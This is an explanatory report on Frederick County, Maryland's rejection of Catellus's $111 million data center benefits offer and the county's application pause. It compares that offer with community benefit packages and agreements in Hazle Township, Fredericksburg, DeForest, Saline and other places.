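Gibson (2026) reported the morning after the general election that Fitzwater had beaten Jeff Holtzinger, in *Frederick County Voters Decide Local Leadership as Maryland Election Results Take Shape*. Grant and Knapp won the at-large seats, and Conklin won in District 1. The other district winners were Jamie Shopland, Christian Benford, Kavonte Duckett and Mason Carter. These were early results, and officials expected to certify the count on 13 November.

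Fitzwater's victory is weak evidence of what voters thought of the campus, because people on either side could find something to like in her record. By November, she had supported the larger zone, paused new applications, announced the deal and rejected it.

After the primaries, Hagen predicted that the Council's majority was "virtually guaranteed" to turn against data centers, because in many races both parties' candidates opposed the larger zone. That may prove right, but a majority requires four of the seven votes, and Grant and Conklin would supply only two. Knapp supported the zone. Duckett and Carter were already on the Council in May 2025, when all seven members agreed to sponsor the original compromise. The majority therefore probably depends on Shopland and Benford, both new members.

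Even a majority could not redraw the zone unless the executive proposed a new map, and Fitzwater supported the current one. Conklin can therefore keep her promise to reverse the rezoning only if Fitzwater changes her mind or a later executive agrees.

The Council has more freedom to change the rules inside the zone because it can pass its own bills. For example, it could require greater distances from homes or stricter noise limits. Those rules could apply to any part of the campus without vested rights, unless the Council exempted projects that already had plans, as it did in 2025.

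### What the pause stops

Gibson reported that under Fitzwater's July pause, the county stopped accepting and processing applications for new substations as well as data center buildings. Substations reduce the voltage from transmission lines to a level that data centers can use, so the pause could also delay a company that has permission for a building but not for the substation it needs.

The second July order requires developers to register their projected energy use with the state's Public Service Commission, but registering does not give them permission to connect to the grid. The order will govern how the county handles applications after the pause ends. The Maryland Department of the Environment says the commission works with power companies to keep large new customers from causing outages for others.

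The pause was due to last six months, and the extension makes it a year. Frederick acted later than some of its neighbors. Prince George's, Howard and Baltimore counties and the city of Baltimore adopted pauses before the primaries, and Montgomery County began a six-month pause on 12 June. Wala Blegay, who sponsored the Prince George's pause, told The BayNet that counties were acting "in a vacuum" because the state and federal governments were not regulating.

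The purpose of Frederick's pause seems to have shifted. In July, Fitzwater's office hoped to use the time for "additional outreach" about how the new zoning rules protected residents. That implied the rules were sound and the county needed to explain them better. In September, the county emphasized evaluating the effects of data centers before approving more.

Neither version stops work that the county has already approved. The Maryland Department of Planning noted in 2025 that data centers were being built under approved site plans, and Rowan and Aligned can keep building under theirs. If those plans cover all the projects the two companies have announced, the campus could reach nearly 900 megawatts without any new application.

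The companies still need permits from the state. Aligned received approval for 172 backup generators in 2025, according to Nature Forward. Rowan still had no permit for the generators at its Bauxite I at the end of that year.

The pause mainly affects the other 1,500 megawatts or so. If it delays all of that capacity by a year, the county would eventually lose a year of revenue from it, or roughly $40 million to $95 million, based on $65 million to $150 million a year for the full campus. That estimate is probably too high for a one-year pause, because Catellus could still look for customers and prepare plans in the meantime.

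The subdivision approval for 1,054 acres is also due to expire during the pause, on 15 December 2026. If the county has not extended it by then and Catellus has not finished dividing the land into lots, Catellus may have to apply again under the rules in force at that time.

The pause is an executive order, so Fitzwater could presumably shorten or extend it again without a council vote.

### The governor's order

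On 23 September, nine days after the rejection, Ramirez reported that Governor Wes Moore had signed an executive order meant to create "strict guardrails" for data centers and make their development more transparent and accountable. The order did not change county zoning or reverse the county's approvals for the campus. A governor's order directs state agencies, so it could affect the campus mostly through state permits and utility rules.

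Moore's plan to repeal the sales tax exemption for data center equipment could matter more to the companies. He won another term in November, so he can pursue the repeal when legislators meet in January. It could cost the companies roughly $1.4 billion in tax, more than twelve times the Catellus package. They would pay less if the repeal excluded data centers that already qualify or took effect after they had bought much of their equipment.

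The legislature might also go further. Apart from the special electricity rate and some incentives to use clean energy, it had set no major statewide restrictions on data centers as of July. Mike Tidwell, a campaigner against data centers who directs the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, expected more than one bill for a moratorium or ban in January, though a bill is much easier to introduce than to pass. But C.T. Wilson, a state delegate who is moving to the Senate, said he would be open to a statewide pause.

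The county's zoning freeze would not have protected Catellus from a new state tax or moratorium.

### What the county lost and kept

By refusing, the county gave up $111 million for the school, the park and the other projects. It also lost Catellus's promised support for a tax on data center equipment, though it can still ask the legislature for one. Catellus can keep its permission for 17.4 million square feet, and it has no new obligation to switch to reclaimed water or create the 433-acre reserve.

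Some of this could return without a new deal. If Catellus still wants to move its buildings, it could ask the Planning Commission for the APFO amendment separately, including the smaller floor area and water savings. But it might offer smaller cuts without the zoning freeze.

By rejecting the offer, the county kept its power over the zoning of the unprotected parts of the site. Fitzwater has supported the campus and is unlikely to propose a map that removes it. She will be in office until late 2030, nearly half of the eight years the contract would have covered. The refusal therefore matters most for the four years or so after that, when a new executive could propose a smaller zone. Until then, it mainly preserves the Council's ability to tighten the zoning rules.

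That power also shrinks as more buildings rise above ground and gain vested rights. The county's pause slows that loss for the rest of the campus, because Catellus cannot get new site plans during the pause. If the county lifts it in July 2027, Catellus would have more than three years to win approvals and start buildings before Fitzwater's term ends.

Catellus therefore needs a freeze less if it can build quickly, but more if customers are slow to arrive or the Council passes stricter rules. It could file another petition, which the same executive would review, but Grant and Conklin would now be among the council members voting on the contract.

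## Was it the largest such offer, and do such offers win consent?

Catellus's offer was not the largest. In June 2026, the developer NorthPoint had offered $165 million to Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, where it wants to build a data center campus for Amazon. Neither package has won approval. Several other places have accepted smaller packages, but there is little evidence that the money changed residents' minds.

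### Where the claim came from

Tom's Hardware used "biggest-ever" in its headline, but its article more carefully described the package as "purported to be the biggest" and credited The Information. *Why Amazon and Microsoft Are Taking Communities' Side Against Utilities*, the original newsletter by Vaughan, was about a wider trend of developers "sweetening financial offers" to get approval for new sites. It is unclear which packages the comparison covered. A count of signed agreements would have excluded both Hazle's package and Frederick's.

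Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household* breaks down the Hazle offer. NorthPoint offered $45 million in household grants, enough for 4,500 households, and $15 million for community projects. The township would also get $7 million a year for 15 years, which it could spend on a police force or lower trash fees. At 5% interest, those 15 payments are worth about $73 million today, so the whole package is worth roughly $133 million. That is still more than Frederick's $111 million, even if Catellus had paid everything on the day of signing.

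The table below compares packages from 2025 and 2026. It leaves out taxes, utility charges, and roads or pipes that a project needs anyway. Most of the figures come from *Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026), a survey of recent deals, and *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Place (developer, where named) | Amount | Form | Outcome |
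|---|---|---|---|
| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania (NorthPoint) | $165 million | Household grants, community fund, payments to the township | Not approved; the township had denied the project before the offer |
| Frederick County, Maryland (Catellus) | $111 million | School, park, training, farmland and other items | Rejected |
| Warrenton, Missouri | $79 million | Mostly payments to the sheriff and emergency services over 15 years | Agreed, with a tax break |
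| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | Ten years of payments and a fire station | Agreed, with a tax break |
| Fredericksburg, Virginia (Penzance) | $40 million | Cash payments tied to a rezoning | Rejected |
| Calvert County, Maryland (Natelli Holdings) | $30 million | A park | Undecided in May 2026 |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | Community foundation and clean energy fund | Signed in late 2025 |
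| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | Community fund | Agreed, with a tax break |
| St. Louis, Missouri | $16 million | Public Wi-Fi and other projects | Terms set, final agreement pending |
| Ellis County, Texas (Compass) | $15 million | Animal shelter | Paid |
| Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania | $14 million | Community benefits agreement | Approved |
| Saline, Michigan (OpenAI, Oracle and others) | $10 million | Recreation center | Project under construction |
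| DeForest, Wisconsin (QTS) | Tens of millions | River restoration, affordable housing and other needs | Project dropped |

Developers have kept raising their offers since September. Seattle DJC's *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026) reported in October that technology companies were also promising to keep fewer secrets and take fewer tax breaks.

### Taxes can dwarf the package

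A ranking that included taxes would look very different. In St. Louis, the developer would pay $16 million in voluntary benefits, but *Toplines on project conditions components and benefits*, a fact sheet on the project, forecasts $206.3 million in tax revenue over ten years for the city's public schools alone. Officials in Joliet, Illinois, expect about $350 million in property and utility taxes over 30 years from a proposed data center, according to Third Way's *No Free Ride*. These taxes are not voluntary contributions, so they aren't comparable with Frederick's $111 million.

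Tax breaks move money the other way, from local governments to developers. Cedar Rapids gets $18 million for its community fund but will return an estimated $529 million in property tax to the developer over 20 years. El Paso, Texas, and its county are giving up around $110 million for the first phase of a data center there, about as much as Catellus offered to pay Frederick.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a community fund should be at least as large as the taxes a government gives up to get it. The Cedar Rapids fund falls far short of that. The city might still gain financially if the project would have gone elsewhere without the rebate, because the property is expected to generate up to $1 billion in tax before the rebate.

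Catellus did not ask Frederick for a tax break, which makes its offer look better than many of the others. But it also had less need of one, since the tax break in Festus covers equipment, which Frederick County does not tax.

### Frederick's offer relative to the size of the campus

The package was large mainly because the campus is large. The $110 million comes to about $46,000 per megawatt at the 2.4 gigawatts Catellus advertises, or about $7.80 per square foot on the reduced campus of 14.1 million square feet.

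St. Louis set a rate of $30 per square foot, almost four times what Catellus offered. The developer in Fredericksburg offered about $40. At those rates, Catellus would have paid $423 million or $564 million for the reduced campus. The recreation center donation in Saline is worth about $4.50 per square foot of data center, although the neighboring township also negotiated a few million dollars for other purposes.

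Floor area is less useful for comparing Frederick with Hazle, because NorthPoint's plans are usually described by acreage. NorthPoint's offer in Hazle came to about $129,000 per acre across 1,280 acres, and Catellus's offer in Frederick came to about $52,000 per acre across 2,100 acres.

Catellus had a good reason to offer less per square foot than the developer in Fredericksburg, though it is hard to say how large the discount should be. The Fredericksburg developer needed a rezoning before it could build anything, while Catellus already had permission to build and was paying for protection against a later change in the rules.

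### Ten agreements compared

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, began collecting data center agreements in early 2026. Its *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes the search. Staff started with Lancaster's, the only signed agreement they knew of that was publicly posted. They then followed leads in blog posts from Brookings and Columbia University, looked for news reports, and requested public records where they could not find a contract. By September the group had added two more agreements, one of which was probably Frederick's.

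These agreements were the easiest to find, so they may not be typical. Companies and officials often negotiate under non-disclosure agreements, and the worst deals might be the hardest to obtain. The agreements are also very different kinds of contract. Only Lancaster's is called a community benefits agreement, and most of the others are development or tax agreements with some benefits attached.

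The group describes all ten agreements as "executed", but Frederick's was not. When the guide came out on 10 September, Catellus's draft was unsigned and still open for public comment. The St. Louis terms do not seem final either, because the guide refers to a "forthcoming final CBA" there. That leaves at most eight agreements in force.

Money is the most common subject. Nine of the ten deal with taxes and eight with payments to the community, but only six cover energy or water, and five cover noise. Environmental terms can also be vague. DeKalb, Illinois, made clean energy optional. Pima County, Arizona, has figures for the developer's contributions, but they are projections, and the developer can decide how much to pay.

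**Enforcement.** Lancaster has the strongest financial protection because its $20 million is secured by a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the developer does not. The contract also sets deadlines for fixing a breach. Pima County, by contrast, cannot ask a court to order the developer to keep its promises.

The guide concludes that none of the agreements has binding job requirements, but its descriptions contradict this. In Warrenton, the developer owes extra payments if it fails to create 70 jobs with average pay of at least $100,000. El Paso can reduce its tax rebate if the developer falls short of 50 jobs. These penalties are binding, though they may be too small to change a company's behavior.

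Some of the other promises are untested. Several people interviewed for the guide knew of no data center that had closed, so rules about cleaning up an abandoned site are still theoretical.

St. Louis would require an independent noise report and figures for electricity and water use every year. Lancaster requires yearly energy reports, but its noise section contains no decibel limit and allows complaints only once every two years. Festus gets no regular reports on water or energy. DeKalb treats building plans as confidential and must let the company review public records requests before releasing anything.

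Data center sites often change hands, as Frederick's did. Marysville, Ohio, lets the developer transfer its agreement to an affiliate or a buyer without the city's approval, and the transfer frees the original developer from liability. Lancaster requires a developer to assign its obligations to the new owner before transferring the land. Most of the agreements allow at least some transfers without the local government's consent.

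### What the guide adds about the Frederick draft

The Federation of American Scientists describes several terms of the Catellus draft that the county's public summary left out. Some were better for the county than the summary suggested. The developer's obligations would have bound later owners of the land, and the developer could not have transferred them without the county's written approval. The county could also have moved money between the listed projects without Catellus's consent, so Carroll Manor Elementary had no guarantee of receiving $30 million.

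The draft would also have limited noise at the edge of the property to 55 decibels, compared with 70 under the site's industrial zoning. Maryland already applies the 55-decibel limit at homes at night, so residents would have benefited mostly during the day.

The water terms were less favorable than the promised 80% cut suggested, because the cut applied only to drinking water. Catellus would have reduced its maximum allocation of drinking water from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000, but the new system could have supplied up to 5.3 million gallons of reclaimed water a day for cooling. The campus's total water supply could have risen from 1.5 million gallons a day to 5.6 million. The maximum supply of reclaimed water would be about 70% of what the county's Ballenger-McKinney plant was discharging in 2024.

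The draft required the county to help secure stored water for periods when the Potomac runs low, in order to meet the state's water consumption rules. It also made the county responsible for designing and building the reclaimed water system, and Catellus would reimburse the cost.

The draft favored Catellus on disputes too. Any county zoning, regulatory or legislative action that reduced density or restricted the use of the site would automatically have been a breach and paused Catellus's deadlines until the county reversed it. This provision seems broader than the zoning freeze county law allows, so a court might have refused to enforce part of it. Both sides would have had to try non-binding arbitration before going to court.

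### DeForest: a good package that few people noticed

DeForest is a village of 12,000 people near Madison, Wisconsin. In early 2026, it dropped a QTS plan to build a $12 billion data center on 1,600 acres, which the village would have had to annex from a neighboring town. *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026) described what the village gave up.

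QTS had agreed to guarantee a taxable value of at least $1.2 billion, worth about $12 million a year in property tax to the village, schools and other local bodies. The guarantee would have protected them if the campus turned out smaller than planned or lost value, though it was not a voluntary payment. QTS would also have paid tens of millions of dollars toward the Yahara River, affordable housing and other needs. The agreement included protections for nearby property owners and electricity customers. Tyler Byrnes of the Wisconsin Policy Forum, a nonpartisan research group, said other development agreements did not have terms like these.

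The village negotiated them mostly in private. Its staff met with QTS and the local utility as early as March 2025, seven months before they announced the project. They published the draft agreement on 9 January 2026. Later that month, Wisconsin Watch reported that DeForest and other communities had worked on data center proposals in secret. The next day, village officials declared the project "no longer viable".

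Kertscher attributes the retreat to objections to data centers in general, false claims about their effects, and anger about the secrecy. The benefits got little attention. Many residents had probably made up their minds before they saw the terms, so DeForest is weak evidence that generous terms fail to persuade people. It is better evidence that a local government should not wait ten months to publish its terms.

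### Hazle Township: $10,000 for every household

Hazle Township's supervisors rejected the land development plans for Project Hazelnut, NorthPoint's 15-building campus, before the company had offered residents any money. The vote in November 2025 was 3–0 (WVIA, 2026), and NorthPoint appealed.

In May 2026, while the appeal was still open, NorthPoint announced a $30 million fund to help residents with higher utility bills and pay for community projects. The Dallas Post's *Hazle Township data center developer announces community development package* reported that township supervisor Jim Montone would not comment because of the litigation. A county judge then ruled that the project should go to the township's zoning hearing board, according to Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules*.

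On 8 June, the supervisors unanimously paused new data center applications for six months. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that opposes the project, celebrated the vote in *Hazle Township, PA Pauses Data Center Development for Six Months* (2026).

NorthPoint then raised its offer to $165 million. Each eligible household would receive $10,000, but only once the first data center received its occupancy certificate. The company also promised to cool the campus entirely with reclaimed wastewater, to conserve two acres for each acre it cleared, and to keep buildings at least 1,500 feet from the nearest house. It sent these terms to residents by letter.

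The larger offer has not resolved the dispute. Some opponents called it bribery, and TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026) reported in late September that many residents still opposed the project. NorthPoint has taken its appeal to a higher state court, according to *Project Hazelnut* in the industry directory Baxtel.

Hazle's supervisors denied the project seven months before the $165 million offer and have not voted on it since, so the township has not refused the money. Residents have not had a vote either, so there is no way to tell what share of them would accept it.

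### Fredericksburg: a rejection about location

The city council of Fredericksburg, Virginia, which has no connection to Frederick, unanimously rejected a data center on 26 August 2026, less than a week before Catellus made its offer. Kiser (2026) reported in *No Byte Tonight* that the hearing ran past midnight.

A company affiliated with the developer Penzance wanted to rezone about 83 acres beside Interstate 95. The city's planning commission had recommended against the project twice, most recently in December 2025. Penzance then halved the project to two buildings totaling about 1 million square feet, lowered their proposed height, and moved the generators to the side facing the highway. It also gave up water cooling, so the site would have used only 2,700 gallons a day.

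In Virginia, a developer can attach voluntary payments or conditions, called "proffers", to a rezoning request. Penzance raised its cash proffers from just over $1 million in December to just over $40 million in August.

Council members praised both the smaller plan and the proffers but rejected the rezoning 7–0. The land was outside the district the city had set aside for data centers in 2025, a problem money could not fix, and members did not want to make an exception. Frederick County, by contrast, had enlarged its own data center zone.

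Fredericksburg is the clearest of the three refusals because the council knew the final terms and voted on the project. Even so, the vote doesn't show that the payments had no influence, since they might have persuaded some members if the site had been in the right place.

### Places that accepted

Saline, Michigan, is getting $10 million for its recreation center from OpenAI, Oracle and other companies behind a $43 billion data center nearby. The money will pay for new locker rooms, a larger play area and a lazy river. But the $10 million didn't help the companies get approval. Leaders of neighboring Saline Township voted against the data center in 2025, but the developer sued, and the township settled in exchange for a few million dollars in benefits.

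Saline's mayor, Brian Marl, showed the companies around the recreation center only after it was clear that the project would go ahead. They called him on the Friday evening before the groundbreaking to offer the $10 million. Marl told Hoplamazian that he didn't think it was "game-changing" for local opinion, and residents were still asking him to stop the project. Construction has started, but the renovation will take a few years.

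Lancaster's agreement came with more conditions, requiring the developers to use only clean energy and limit their water use to 20,000 gallons a day. World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* calls it the first public agreement of its kind for a data center, as far as its researchers know. The agreement left much of the detail, including the hiring plan, for the developers and the city to settle later, so it is too early to judge how much Lancaster will gain.

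The supervisors of Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, voted 2–0 to approve part of a 16-building complex the same week Catellus made its offer. WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026) reported that the plan included a $14 million community benefits agreement and that residents had opposed the plan. The officials' approval does not show that the agreement won over residents.

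Some communities elsewhere have already received benefits. Compass paid the $15 million for the animal shelter in Ellis County, and teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, received $50,000 bonuses, which Hoplamazian attributes to Meta.

A town can also welcome a data center without negotiating an agreement, as Ellendale, North Dakota, did. Its mayor, Don Flaherty, admits that it may have been naive not to seek a formal one with the developer, Applied Digital. The town's tax base has more than tripled, and he expects hundreds of local jobs, but some rents have doubled and trucks have damaged the roads. An agreement might have paid for road repairs or help with housing.

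### Why the money may not persuade people

Distrust is one explanation, especially in Osage County, Oklahoma. If people think a company is hiding something, a donation can make them more suspicious. A volunteer fire department there turned down $250,000 from Google, more than its annual budget, because of residents' concerns about a planned data center. County commissioner Steve Talburt refused to sign non-disclosure agreements and later declined extra money for schools or infrastructure.

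An offer can also remind people of an earlier broken promise. In Calvert County, Maryland, Natelli Holdings offered to build a $30 million park if officials approved its data center. The data center would occupy land that an energy company had donated in 2018 for a park the county never built. Carol Hall, a county resident since 1974, told The Daily Record (2026) that she would like a park, but added, "don't do it as a trade-off".

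Timing probably matters, but these cases don't show when it is best to make an offer. DeForest published its terms before the project had approval, and NorthPoint made its large offer after a denial. Frederick tried to negotiate after the county had approved most of the campus. The problem in both DeForest and Frederick was that residents had little time to consider the terms before the deal collapsed.

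Some harms are also hard to offset with a park or a school. Tech Policy Press' *Community benefits from a hyperscale data center are a mighty tall order* emphasizes air pollution and higher electricity prices. A local fund might help with bills, but it can't clean the air. Physical limits on the project are more useful for such harms, but Penzance removed almost all of its water use and moved its generators and still didn't win consent.

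It may also matter who negotiates. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) explains that a developer can sign these agreements with local groups as well as with a government, and that the community agrees in return to support the project or at least not oppose it. A county can't make that promise for its residents. Fitzwater could have signed a contract with Catellus, but the referendum's organizers would have been free to keep campaigning.

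Opposition has also become broader. People interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists' guide said residents used to complain about noise or the distance to their homes, but over the previous six to twelve months more of them had come to reject data centers altogether. Residents who want no data centers at all are unlikely to accept one in exchange for local benefits. Many of the interviewees were officials or worked in economic development, so they may underestimate how specific people's objections are. But voters in Monterey Park, California, did ban data centers in June 2026, with 86% in favor.

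Polling has found that most Americans support building data centers in general but are skeptical about projects in their own communities. It does not show whether money would make them less skeptical. A better test would describe the same project to two random groups of residents and mention the benefits to only one. No such poll appears to have been done in Frederick.

These cases can't show whether such offers win consent. Journalists are more likely to report on a community that rejects a large offer than on one that accepts a new fire station. Developers also tend to offer more when they expect to lose. NorthPoint and Penzance both raised their offers after setbacks, so large packages would often fail even if the money helped. Projects can also succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to benefits, such as a lawsuit in Saline or a zoning map in Fredericksburg.

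### Compensation or a bribe?

The best argument for these agreements is that a community may get the data center even if it objects. Saline Township voted against one that is now under construction. When a project is hard to stop, an agreement can at least make the developer pay for some of the damage. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) argues that agreements can address public concerns if companies are open with residents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* adds that agreements can set stricter monitoring rules than a permit does and create resident boards with real authority.

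Critics object that developers are buying permission. The charge is easiest to understand in Hazle, where each household would receive cash only if the project went ahead. NorthPoint calls the money a grant and says residents' comments shaped the package. The offer differs from an ordinary bribe, which goes secretly to an official for personal gain. Hazle's households would live near the campus, and paying the people a project burdens is usually fairer than paying others. But because the money depends on the project going ahead, every household also has a reason to overlook harms to its neighbors.

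Daniel Metzger, a legal expert at Columbia University, told Hoplamazian that anti-bribery laws make it hard for a local government to accept benefits explicitly in return for approving a project. Agreements are safer when the benefits relate to the harm a project may cause, such as payments for the emergency services it will use. Informal donations avoid some of this difficulty, but a town may not be able to enforce them.

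DRRAs give Maryland counties a clearer legal route. Governor Wes Moore's energy office has told counties to make "wish lists" for data center developers. That is practical advice for a county that already wants a data center, but it can suggest to undecided residents that their leaders are negotiating benefits before the community has agreed to host one.

The two sides also negotiate as unequals. Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute said the evidence on whether agreements improve outcomes is mixed, especially in small towns. Communities struggle to hold a developer to its promises, and the benefits can disappear if the company goes bankrupt or sells the site.

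New Jersey is trying to help with the first of these problems. The *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* from the state's economic development authority (NJEDA) describes technical assistance and model documents for towns that want to evaluate or negotiate an agreement. Experts quoted by The Baltimore Banner instead stressed openness, saying officials should explain how they reached a decision and what they expect the community to gain.
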